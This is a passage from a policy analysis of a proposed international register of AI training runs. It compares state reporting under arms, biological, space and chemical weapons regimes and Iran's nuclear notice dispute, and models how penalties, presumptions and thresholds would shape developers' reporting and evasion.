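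No available method offers that precision for every developer, so a presumption covering all FLOP totals would be premature. A presumption about particular facts would be easier to justify. A cloud provider's invoice could already support one about a run's dates, location and chip-hours, because the provider has less reason than the developer to lie about them. The presumption could extend to the run's FLOP total once a verifier had re-run parts of the computation.

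A treaty could also make the presumption depend on cooperation, so that a developer that refused an inspection would lose the benefit of its entry. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. For ambiguous results, they suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site, and demanding that the machines stop only in extreme cases. Courts could suspend the presumption during such an inquiry.

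A court should give a missing entry much less weight and should not presume from it that the company did not carry out a training run. This is especially true at 10^25 FLOP, because a run of that size could fit in a building that no one would identify from satellite images.

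## How well states report to existing registers

A court that relies on a register needs most of the required reports to arrive on time and without serious errors. No register of training runs exists, so the evidence comes from the reports on arms sales, laboratories, satellites and chemicals that governments have made to international bodies for decades. There is some evidence that more states report under a binding duty than in response to a request, but much less that their reports are more accurate. Supporters of a mandatory register tend to assume that a binding duty produces better reports.

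### Arms sales and biological laboratories

The General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 to record international transfers of major weapons such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. The Assembly requests yearly reports but does not require them. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 member states have reported at least once, but far fewer report in any one year. A tally by the ATT Secretariat, which serves the Arms Trade Treaty, appears to show 72 reports to the UN register for 2023, 76 for 2024 and 72 for 2025. Each total is less than two-fifths of the UN's 193 members. The low rate matters less than it seems because the largest exporters report fairly consistently, and their reports also cover their customers' purchases.

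The Arms Trade Treaty is a useful comparison because it requires yearly reports on much the same weapons as the UN register. Its parties filed 81 reports for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 70 for 2025. The 2025 figure will probably rise, as the 2024 figure did from 72 in an earlier ATT Secretariat count. The treaty has a little under 120 parties, so roughly 60 to 70 per cent of them report. That is well above the UN register's rate, but states that chose to join an arms treaty were probably already more willing to report. The two records also overlap, since 41 of the 70 treaty reports for 2025 went to UNODA as well.

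The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. Members promised these reports at a review conference, but the treaty does not require them. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025) counts a record 113 reports in 2024, up from 105 in 2023 and 17 in 1987. About 60 per cent of members now report, which is close to the Arms Trade Treaty's rate even though they have no legal duty to do so, but reaching that level took nearly 40 years.

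*BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes concerns about the completeness and accuracy of these reports, and notes that few people analyse them and that many are closed to outsiders. The BWC Implementation Support Unit publishes a report on its *CBM Report Submissions* page only if the state that filed it agrees. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 113 reports are any more reliable than the first 17 were.

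### Satellites and chemicals

The 1975 Registration Convention requires states to register the objects they launch into space and send the details to the UN. By 2023, countries had launched almost 17,000 satellites and registered 15,550 of them, or over 90%, according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office. The office's annual highlights, in a copy hosted on Gondola, list a record 2,636 registrations in 2025. The convention does not account for all registrations, because states have also registered satellites voluntarily under a 1961 General Assembly resolution.

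The convention asks states to register objects only "as soon as practicable", so it is hard to say how many registrations are late. The UN's processing adds to the delay. The United States sent one set of registration data on 29 September 2025, and the UN circulated it on 23 December (United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025)). If the developer of the example run filed on the first day of training and the registrar took as long to circulate the entry, other governments would see it on day 85 of 90.

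Some gaps come from uncertainty about who has to file. DIPublico's *Lost in Space* describes two satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, that were still missing from the UN register after more than 15 years in operation. The convention requires the "launching state" to register a satellite, and several countries can qualify when a company in one buys a launch from another. A register of training runs would have the same problem with a developer that rents chips abroad, unless the treaty specified whether the developer's country or the data centre's must report.

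The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a binding reporting duty with inspections. Its 193 members must declare certain chemicals, and the plants that make or use them, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They must declare each year's activities by 31 March of the next year. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states that declared on time for 2025 and 69 for 2024. OPCW (2025) lists 68 for 2023.

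The share of declaring states recorded as on time falls as late declarations arrive. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) put it at 83 per cent for 2024, because 69 of the 83 states that had declared activities by the end of May had met the deadline. Seven more had declared by the following March, which lowered the rate to 77 per cent. Belgium missed the deadline by a day and Kuwait by almost a year.

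States are more punctual in declaring planned activities. For 2026, 21 of 24 states met the deadline for facilities that handle the most dangerous chemicals, and 35 of 37 met it for plants that handle the next two categories. This is encouraging for a register that depends on advance notice, although states with such plants probably have more experienced officials.

The OPCW can also check accuracy, because exporting and importing states both declare transfers of listed chemicals. OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers declared above the reporting threshold for 2023, or 70 per cent. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can cause a mismatch even if both states report it accurately. Inspectors also visited 200 industrial sites in 2024, about 4 per cent of those open to inspection. They recorded no uncertainties, but after 108 of the visits they recommended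 adding information to the declarations. Three other plants turned out not to qualify for inspection because of errors in their declarations.

Under a safeguard borrowed from the Film Register Treaty, contradictory statements lose their presumption of truth. If developers and data-centre operators disagreed about FLOP totals as often as exporters and importers disagree about chemicals, most totals would have no evidentiary effect. The training-run treaty would have to ignore differences below a set margin.

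A state's declaration can stay false for years even under a binding duty to declare, as Syria's did. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and had amended its first declaration 20 times by the end of 2024, adding a weapons production plant, four research sites and activities involving six chemical agents. Of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised, 19 remained open. Inspectors gained wider access only after President Assad's government fell in December 2024. In 2025 they visited at least two places that Syria may have been required to declare (OPCW, 2026). Stratfor's *Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical weapons. In ten years of questioning, the OPCW had established that the declaration was incomplete but had not learned where the missing weapons were.

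| System | Duty to report | Participation | Timeliness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN arms register | Request | About 72 reports for 2025, from 193 UN members | No comparable figure | No inspection |
| Biological Weapons Convention reports | Political promise | 113 reports in 2024, about 60% of members | No comparable figure | No inspection; many reports not public |
| Registration Convention | Treaty | Over 90% of satellites launched by 2023 | No fixed deadline | No inspection, but other states can track satellites |
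| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty | 90 states declared activities for 2024; one member had never made an initial industry declaration | 77% of the 90 on time | Discrepancies in 70% of larger transfers |

### Iran and Code 3.1

A dispute over Iran's nuclear plants was about when the duty to report them begins. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran's agreement requires it to provide design information on a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more technical document, sets the exact deadline.

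The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) explains the two versions of the code. The original version required states to give notice at least 180 days before nuclear material entered a facility, so a state could lawfully build almost the whole plant in secret. In 1992 the IAEA's board changed the rule to require notice as soon as a state decided to build a facility or authorised its construction, whichever came first. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* recounts that Iran accepted the change in February 2003, after a controversy over its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was returning to the 180-day rule. The agency replied that neither side could change the arrangements alone.

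On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Iran said that construction had begun in the second half of 2007 and that the plant would operate in 2011, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). The notice was about two years late under the modified rule but at least nine months early under the 180-day rule, which would not have required it until about July 2010 at the earliest.

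The IAEA also doubted Iran's dates. Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. If Iran had decided to build the plant before March 2007, it would have broken a reporting rule that it accepted at the time. Iran said it had originally prepared the site as an emergency centre, so the images could not establish when it had decided to put an enrichment plant there. The agency asked for the original drawings and for access to the designers, and concluded that the notice was late even if Iran's dates were correct.

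Inspectors toured Fordow that October and found that it matched the design Iran had submitted, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. But Iran's late notice still left the agency less confident that Iran was not building other plants in secret.

The legal consequence of late notice was less clear. In March 2009, before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's legal adviser assessed Iran's conduct over a reactor at Arak and a planned power plant at Darkhovin. He found it inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements but thought it "difficult to conclude" that Iran had breached the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement's wording was broad, and for some 22 years the IAEA had accepted that the 180-day rule satisfied it. More than 60 other states were not yet bound by anything like the modified code.

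Outside experts disagreed about whether the Subsidiary Arrangements were binding. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), argued that Iran had broken its obligations whether it decided to build before or after March 2007. The law scholar Dan Joyner replied that the arrangements might have no legal force (Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner*, 2010). Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified code, and an Iranian official later called it "merely a suggestion" (South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*).

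In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement, including the modified code, according to the UN Security Council (2011). Iran agreed to apply the code again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. In a statement carried by IRNA (2024), Iran described the code as one of several "voluntary transparency measures" that it could drop because the United States had left the deal. Eighteen years after Iran first accepted the code, the two sides still disagreed about whether it was binding.

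### When notice of a training run should fall due

A register could require notice when a decision is made, as the modified code does, or a set time before a physical event, as the original did. In the example run, the developer might book its chips 180 days before training starts and choose the numbers of parameters and tokens 30 days before.

| Event that triggers the duty | When it happens | What proves the date | Main weakness |
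|---|---|---|---|
| Booking the chips | 180 days before the start | A contract with another company | The plan may change; a developer with its own chips signs no contract |
| Settling parameters and tokens | 30 days before the start | The developer's internal documents | The developer controls the evidence |
| A fixed period, such as 60 days, before the first training step | 60 days before the start | Machine logs | Nobody can show that notice is late until training begins |
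| Passing 10^25 FLOP | 7.5 days after the start | Machine logs | The run is already under way |

Setting a notice deadline by counting back from the start probably works better for training runs than it did for nuclear plants. Construction takes up most of the time in a nuclear project, so most of the work is over by the time a state gives notice 180 days before operation. A developer that gives notice 60 days before the first training step has not yet done any of the run's computation, and the authority has time to ask questions. A developer that decides to extend a smaller run past the threshold should have to give notice as soon as the plan changes.

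A rule based on a decision gives earlier warning but is open to disputes like the one over Fordow. Companies make large investments in stages, and any of several meetings could count as the decision. Satellite images of a new data centre would help no more than they did at Fordow, because they do not show what the owner intends to train there. If drafters want the earlier warning, they should name documents that developers have to create anyway, such as a chip contract or a budget approval, and require developers to keep them.

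The deadline also belongs in the treaty. If it has to go in a technical annex so that states can update it, the treaty should say that the annex is binding and that no state may return to an older version on its own. The obligation in the main text should be specific, because the broad terms of Iran's agreement made it hard to call late notice a breach.

If Iran's notice had been prima facie evidence of its contents, the IAEA would have had to disprove the 2007 date with papers that only Iran held. A presumption of accuracy should not cover a date that determines whether the filer filed on time.

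Iran said it placed a plant at Fordow because of the threat of military attack on Natanz, and the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025. A government that fears sabotage of its data centres would have a similar reason to delay telling rivals where a training run will take place. This is another argument for leaving information about the location with the host government.

### Missile launches

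The closest parallel to rivals warning each other about training runs is notice of missile launches. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other, at least 24 hours ahead, the planned date, launch area and impact area of any test of a long-range ballistic missile. The agreement was still in force in 2023, when Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States but said it would keep sending launch notices.

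The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extends the same idea to many countries but is not legally binding. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains that subscribing states promise to declare their missile policies each year and to give notice before each missile or space launch, posting both on a platform run by Austria. The consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026) reports that these states held their 25th annual meeting in May 2026. Neither arrangement seems to publish how often its members comply.

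China has not subscribed to the code, although it has had a separate notification agreement with Russia since 2009. After one Chinese missile test, Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received advance notice. The United States complained that its notice had come only a few hours before the launch and lacked detail (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*).

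Launch notices work largely because the sender benefits. A rival's satellites will detect the launch within minutes, and mistaking a test for an attack could start a nuclear war. The notice also reveals little that the rival would not soon learn anyway. A training run does not trigger a rival's warning systems, and a rival could learn a good deal about the developer's plans from the register entry.

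Washington and Beijing might still accept a notice as limited as the one from 1988, giving only the developer's name and the dates of a large run. Such a notice would be most useful for the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September. It would omit the size of the run, so a court could not use it to decide whether the developer had crossed a compute threshold.

### What the legal duty adds

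The best evidence that a legal duty matters comes from within the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the deadline and the reminders are the same for everyone. States with activities to declare must report them, while states with none can choose whether to send a "nil" declaration. For 2024, 90 states declared activities, but only 11 of the roughly 100 others sent a nil declaration. The duty probably explains part of that difference, but it might also be partly because many of the others are small states with little reason to write.

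The OPCW finds errors in states' reports because it has inspectors and two sets of trade figures to compare. The legal duty to report explains neither the errors nor their discovery. States' biological reports may contain just as many errors, but nobody checks them. A register of training runs that started inspections would therefore look less accurate at first than one that never checked its reports.

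Satellites' visibility probably explains much of the space register's high coverage. Anyone with the right radar can track a satellite, and UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* offers a public index that shows which objects remain unregistered, so others can point out a government's omissions. An undeclared training run would not show up as missing in this way.

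Late reports often have administrative causes. Some governments still send classified chemical declarations by diplomatic pouch, which OPCW (2026) says can delay them, so the organisation has built a secure electronic system. UN offices offer training and guidance, including the workshops in three languages described in UNODA's *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops* (2025) and UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025). Wealthy states can also have trouble meeting deadlines. Ireland and Singapore were among the three states that warned the OPCW of difficulties with the 2026 deadline, and Denmark had done so the year before.

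Four registers are too few to show how much each of these causes contributes, because there are at least five causes, counting self-interest, and they overlap. For example, the chemical treaty has both a legal duty and inspectors, while the space treaty has a legal duty and objects that everyone can see. States also choose which treaties to join, and the percentages measure different things, since one is a share of satellites and another is a share of governments. A fairer test would compare the same states before and after a voluntary report became compulsory.

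### From governments to companies

Private developers would report through their governments, as chemical companies do. In Britain, organisations enter their declarations in a secure government database, and the national authority passes them to the OPCW, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. This works only where national law obliges companies to report. At the end of 2024, 29 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had yet to tell the OPCW that they had passed such a law. A government without one could join a register of training runs and have nothing to file.

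Administrative capacity should matter much less for developers, because a company that can spend $170 million on the example run can fill in a short form. Its government might still be slow to pass the form on, so a treaty could let developers file with the international registrar and their own government at the same time.

A legal duty to report may also work better on companies than on states. None of the four registers can fine a government for a late report, and the OPCW mostly sends reminders and offers help. National authorities can fine a developer, take it to court and, in some countries, bar its products from the market. But a developer probably has a stronger incentive to conceal information than a government declaring an ordinary chemical plant, because rivals could use what the developer discloses. Participation in the OECD's voluntary AI scheme suggests that self-interest alone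 will not persuade every large developer to report.

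## How each register would change enforcement and developers' conduct

A fine affects a developer's conduct only if an authority can find and prove the violation, and the authority with the most reason to act may be in another country. Suppose the developer of the example run trains its model in one country and, without a safety plan, sells it in a second, where the law requires a plan for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

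### The same run under three registers

The table shows what the second country's regulator can do if the developer reports the run accurately, reports it as 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or does not report it. For designs that depend on membership, the table assumes that the country has joined the register.

| Developer's report | Register | What the regulator knows | What it must still prove | What it can order |
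|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mandatory evidentiary or participants-only | Who trained the model, when and with how much computation | Only the missing plan, unless the developer rebuts the size | A fine and a halt to local sales |
| Accurate | Information-only | The same, if it looks | The missing plan and the size, for which the developer's own entry will usually be enough | The same |
| Too low | Mandatory evidentiary or participants-only | A declared total below the threshold | That the entry is wrong and the plan is missing | The same, plus any national penalty for false entries |
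| Too low | Information-only | The same declared total | The true size and the missing plan, with no presumption to overcome | The same, plus any penalty under general laws against deception |
| None | Mandatory evidentiary | That a model on sale has no entry | That the run took place, that it exceeded the threshold, and that the plan is missing | The same, plus any national penalty for not reporting |
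| None | Participants-only or information-only | That a model on sale has no entry, which may be lawful | The same | A fine and a halt to local sales; a penalty for not reporting only if national law requires a report |

When the entry is accurate, the type of register matters little, because a court would probably hold the developer to its own figure anyway. When the developer under-reports, an evidentiary register can leave the regulator worse off than an information-only one, because the court starts from the registered 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the regulator has to overturn that figure with records from a foreign data centre. This disadvantage would disappear if regulators could use an unverified total but developers could not benefit from it.

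None of the registers would let a regulator shut down machines in another country. The regulator can keep the model off its own market, and it can collect a fine if the developer has assets it can seize. If the developer trained the model for internal use and does no business in the regulator's country, the regulator has to ask the developer's government to act. A mandatory treaty would strengthen that request, because a government that ignored an unreported run would be breaking its own obligation.

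### What a presumption adds to the expected penalty

A presumption can deter violations by making them easier to prove. Suppose the regulator can fine the developer €300 million, which is the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. It has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the violation and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance of proving it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by both chances. If a presumption about the size of the run raises the chance of proof to 80 per cent, the expected penalty doubles:

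€300 million × 0.5 × 0.4 = €60 million

€300 million × 0.5 × 0.8 = €120 million

The percentages are invented, since no regulator has brought enough cases to measure them. If obeying the safety law would cost €80 million, including the cost of delays to the launch, a reporting developer that cared only about money would obey the law if the presumption applied and break it otherwise. The government would not need to raise the fine or hire inspectors.

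This works only if the developer files an entry. Without one, the chance of detection might fall to 20 per cent and the chance of proof would stay at 40 per cent, so the expected penalty for breaking the safety law would be only €24 million.

A presumption can even discourage reporting. Without it, the developer's cheapest course after reporting is to break the safety law, at an expected cost of €60 million, which is €36 million more than hiding the run. The presumption makes obeying the law the cheapest course after reporting, at €80 million, and so widens the gap to €56 million. If registration also brought in €40 million of business from customers that insist on it, the presumption would lead the developer to hide a run it would otherwise report.

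A presumption that developers can also rely on would make under-reporting more attractive. For example, under-reporting a run as 9 × 10^25 FLOP might cut the regulator's chance of proving its case from 40 to 20 per cent, which would reduce the expected penalty from €60 million to €30 million.

Companies also worry about scandals, recalls and losing staff, so the calculation overstates how readily they would hide a run. Hiding a run is also difficult once the model is on sale, because anyone can ask why it isn't in the register. The calculation is more realistic for models used only inside the company.

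### Making omission cost more than disclosure

The most obvious remedy is a separate fine for not reporting, on top of the fine for the missing safety plan. The table adds remedies one at a time, again with invented probabilities.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of proof | Fines at stake | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported run, no presumption | 50% | 40% | €300 million | €60 million |
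| Reported run, with a presumption | 50% | 80% | €300 million | €120 million |
| Undeclared run, no further remedy | 20% | 40% | €300 million | €24 million |
| Undeclared run, with a separate €300 million fine for omission | 20% | 40% | €600 million | €48 million |
| The same, with a presumption against the developer | 20% | 80% | €600 million | €96 million |
| The same, with reports from cloud providers | 40% | 80% | €600 million | €192 million |

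The second fine would raise the expected cost of hiding a run to €48 million. The developer with €40 million of business at stake would then report, because reporting and obeying the law costs it a net €40 million. A developer that gained nothing from registration would still hide the run, because reporting and obeying would cost it the full €80 million. It would report only once a presumption against it raised the expected cost of hiding to €96 million.

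New York's penalty is far too small to have this effect on its own. Under N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, the developer would owe $90,000 for having no statement on file during the run, about what the chips cost every 70 minutes. At $1,000 a day, the penalties would take more than 800 years to reach $300 million.

The comparison makes New York's rule look a little weaker than it is, because operating without a statement is unlawful there whatever the size of the fine, and the European figure is only a maximum. But Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the same maximum fine for a misleading answer to the Commission's request for information, so a developer cannot lower its maximum by lying instead of staying silent.

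McKernon and colleagues prefer penalties based on turnover because a fixed sum that would ruin a small academic team means little to a large laboratory. They cite Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion, about 1.9 per cent of its sales revenue, for installing software to cheat American emissions tests. A register should penalise a false entry at least as heavily as a missing one, because otherwise developers would be better off filing a false figure than filing nothing.

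A missing entry does not show that a run took place, so the presumption against the developer needs a further condition. The law could require an authority to show first that the developer had used enough chip time for a run above the threshold. For 10^26 FLOP, at the speed assumed for the example run, this is about 69 million chip-hours on connected machines. The court would then presume that the run exceeded the threshold unless the developer produced its logs.

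Many innocent companies use that much computation to answer users' questions, but they could show this from ordinary records. Similarly, if an exporter withholds necessary information in an anti-dumping investigation, WTO rules let the authority decide on the facts available, even if the result is worse for the exporter. The rule for training runs could not be used in American criminal trials.

Tougher penalties also make honest mistakes more expensive. A treaty could waive the fine for a developer that used a published estimation method, kept its working papers and corrected the entry promptly. The waiver should not extend to the safety duties that depend on the run's size. The European margin of error is 30 per cent of the reported figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If the waiver covered those duties and allowed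 the same margin, a developer expecting 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could report 9.3 × 10^25 and avoid both the safety plan and the fine.

### Checks by customers and cloud providers

McKernon and colleagues would enforce their register mainly through developers' customers and only secondarily through fines on developers. Any business using a model that qualifies for the register would have to check that the developer had registered it. They compare this with banks' duty to verify their customers' identities and American pharmacies' duty to check that a prescriber is licensed.

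The registrar would publish a searchable list of models and give each one an identifier. The duty to use only registered models could start 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give businesses time to learn about it. Businesses that used unregistered models would then face fines proportional to the scale of use and, for large organisations, to turnover. McKernon and colleagues do not think it worthwhile to prosecute ordinary members of the public. They expect developers to respond by guaranteeing to large clients that the models they supply are registered.

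This remedy is particularly useful to a regulator in another country, which cannot search the data centre but can inspect the local hospital, bank or software company that uses the model. The threat of losing those customers may also influence the developer more than a fine that the regulator cannot collect.

A customer can confirm that a model has an entry in the register, but not that the entry's figures are true. A missing entry does not prove that the developer broke the rules, because models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP do not have to be registered. The customer would have to rely on the developer's claim that an unlisted model fell below that threshold. A regulator could require developers to put the claim in writing, so that a customer could sue if it were false. These measures would not affect models that a developer does not offer to customers.

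Cloud providers are better placed to check the figures because they know how many chip-hours they have sold. Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals to use that knowledge. One would have providers report how much computation each developer uses. Another, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, would require American providers to collect information about a customer's business, staff and intended uses, and to report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Trager and colleagues suggest that providers refuse to serve companies without a licence for large training runs.

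A register could use the same idea without a licensing system. Providers could ask for an entry number before letting one customer use more than 7 million chip-hours in 90 days, which is roughly what a run of 10^25 FLOP requires. The provider would then file its own figure for chip-hours, and the registrar could compare it with the developer's total. In the calculation above, such reports doubled the chance of detecting an undeclared run.

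Providers have little incentive to be strict with a customer that spends $170 million on a single run. McKernon and colleagues warn of similar conflicts when governments leave their work to private companies, citing credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft. Providers would therefore need to face penalties for failing to report. The arrangement would also miss developers that own their data centres, so authorities would need to carry out inspections or get reports from chip sellers in those cases.

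### Staying below the threshold

Some ways of avoiding a register are legal, so penalties for omission will not prevent them. The simplest is to stop training just below the threshold. No study appears to have measured whether AI developers do this, but there is good evidence of similar behavior in American mergers.

US law requires companies to notify the government of a planned merger if its value exceeds a threshold that usually rises each year. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) summarises a study by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, who found an unusually large number of mergers just below the threshold between 2001 and 2019. The cluster moved with the threshold each year and did not appear among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt, so it is hard to attribute to chance or a preference for round numbers. Deals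 between companies in the same industry, which regulators have most reason to examine, were more likely to fall in the cluster.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that after the US abruptly raised the threshold, investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, a study of about 4,000 changes of ownership among American dialysis clinics, found that exemption from notification reduced the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 per cent. The authorities forced a sale in up to 90 per cent of reported deals that would have left patients with very little choice of clinic, but they almost never acted against exempt deals, even those that created monopolies.

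The exempt mergers were as open to legal challenge as the reported ones, but the authorities were not notified of them. This evidence supports mandatory notification more than prima facie effect, because enforcement depended on the authorities learning of a merger in time, not on any presumption created by the filing. The comparison with AI is imperfect because American merger rules also make companies wait before closing a deal, whereas a register alone would not impose a delay.

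Developers can adjust the size of a run more easily than merging companies can adjust a price, because no seller has to agree. Training on 5 per cent fewer tokens would bring a run planned at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP below 10^26. The developer of the example run would have to cut its tokens by 17 per cent. However, the incentive to shrink a run comes mostly from the duties attached to the threshold. Developers have little reason to avoid an information-only register, but much more reason to avoid one that makes an expensive safety plan enforceable.

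Regulators could set the reporting threshold well below the threshold for other duties. If reporting began at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the safety plan became compulsory at 10^26, a developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 would avoid the plan but still have to report the run. The authority would at least see any cluster of runs just below 10^26. Wollmann suggests a simpler form for small mergers, and regulators could offer one for smaller training runs too.

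An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, would also have covered models likely to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer who trimmed a training run to stay below the compute threshold would then have gained little unless the trimming also weakened the model. But a dispute over that rule would be about the model's performance, which a register entry cannot settle.

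### Splitting, reusing and relocating runs

Developers can also try to divide a run so that no part of it reaches the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) estimates that the cost of doing this rises steeply with the threshold, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

American merger law has a general rule against such manoeuvres. Authorities may disregard an arrangement that companies adopt to avoid filing and apply the law to what the deal really does. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes a dispute over a deal in which Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, an AI chip maker, and agreed to hire its key employees, but did not buy the company. The two companies apparently made no merger filing, and in March 2026 two senators suggested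 that Nvidia might have broken the rule.

A rule based on purpose would be difficult to apply to training, because developers often have good technical reasons for training in stages and a foreign regulator would struggle to prove that the real reason was avoidance. Mechanical rules are easier to enforce. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that the United States count fine-tuning toward the total once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original computation. It also recommends adjusting the total for a model built from an earlier one to reflect the computation its developer saved.

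The European rule on modifying another company's model also applies mechanically, once the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifying company cannot know or estimate the original total and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The original developer therefore cannot defeat the rule by keeping its total secret. An international register could use a similar default.

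Training thresholds do not count extra computation during use, which is harder to cover. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a threshold included it, the total would depend on how each customer used the model, so a developer could not state it in advance. The paper also notes that many techniques for using extra computation stop helping after a point, which limits the loophole. *Beyond Training* notes that even the most detailed technical defence of the European threshold leaves enforcement during use an open problem.

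A developer could also move the run to a country outside the register. There seems to be no study of whether AI developers relocate for this reason, but a similar practice is common in shipping. Shipowners can choose which country registers a ship, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage. Other countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their ports. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on selling models whose training runs were not registered.

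Moving a training run to another country is harder than re-registering a ship, because the developer would need about 39,000 chips there for the example run, though it may be able to rent them. A treaty could make both the developer's home country and the data centre's country responsible for reporting. The developer would then have to move its headquarters as well as its computation to avoid reporting. A participants-only register would be more exposed to relocation, because a country could attract data centres by staying out.

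### The burden on developers that comply

Filling in the form would cost an honest developer only €30,000, even if it took 200 hours of staff time at €150 an hour. Giving register entries evidentiary effect would raise the cost, because lawyers would want to check every figure that a court might later presume true, and the developer would have to keep its logs for years. These costs would burden small companies most, if falling training costs brought them above the threshold.

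McKernon and colleagues would reduce the work by grouping related models into families and letting developers keep full entries only for the most capable models. This approach would be hard to apply to a register of runs, because each run has its own dates and compute total.

Wollmann's dialysis study suggests that authorities can examine more filings cheaply. It estimates that requiring notice of every merger would have cost the agencies about $10 million and brought benefits of about $2.1 billion. But the estimate leaves out the companies' costs. The harm from dialysis mergers is also well understood, and authorities can prevent it by blocking a sale. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for training runs.

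Competition from developers that hide their training runs may be a greater burden on compliant developers. In the earlier calculation, a developer that reported its run and followed the safety law spent €80 million, while a rival that hid its run and broke the law faced an expected penalty of €24 million. Developers that intend to comply therefore have a reason to support heavy penalties for leaving runs off the register.

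### Registration mistaken for approval

Customers may assume that a registered model is safe. McKernon and colleagues would let developers display a logo or "stamp of approval" to show that they had registered a model, although the register would not approve models. They compare this mark with the padlock that web browsers display for sites with a security certificate. That precedent is unfortunate, because the padlock showed only that the connection was secure, and fraudulent sites could display it too. Google replaced it in Chrome in 2023 after research in which only 11 per cent of participants understood precisely what it meant.

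Mistaking registration for proof of safety could be more harmful with AI models, because current tests cannot certify a model as safe. A hospital might skip its own tests after finding the model on an official list. A developer sued over an injury might cite the entry as evidence that it had taken care. Giving entries prima facie effect could make both more likely, since people may not notice that a court presumes only the date or the FLOP total to be true.

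People are probably more likely to read an entry as an endorsement if the register is voluntary than if it is mandatory. Companies join voluntary schemes partly to impress clients, and an entry distinguishes them from competitors that have none. If every large model had to be registered, customers would have less reason to treat an entry as a mark of quality.

US rules require medical device manufacturers to register their factories with the Food and Drug Administration, but forbid them to suggest that registration means official approval of the factory or its products. An AI register could have the same ban and issue a plain number instead of a logo. The treaty could also state that an entry is not evidence of a model's safety in any proceeding.
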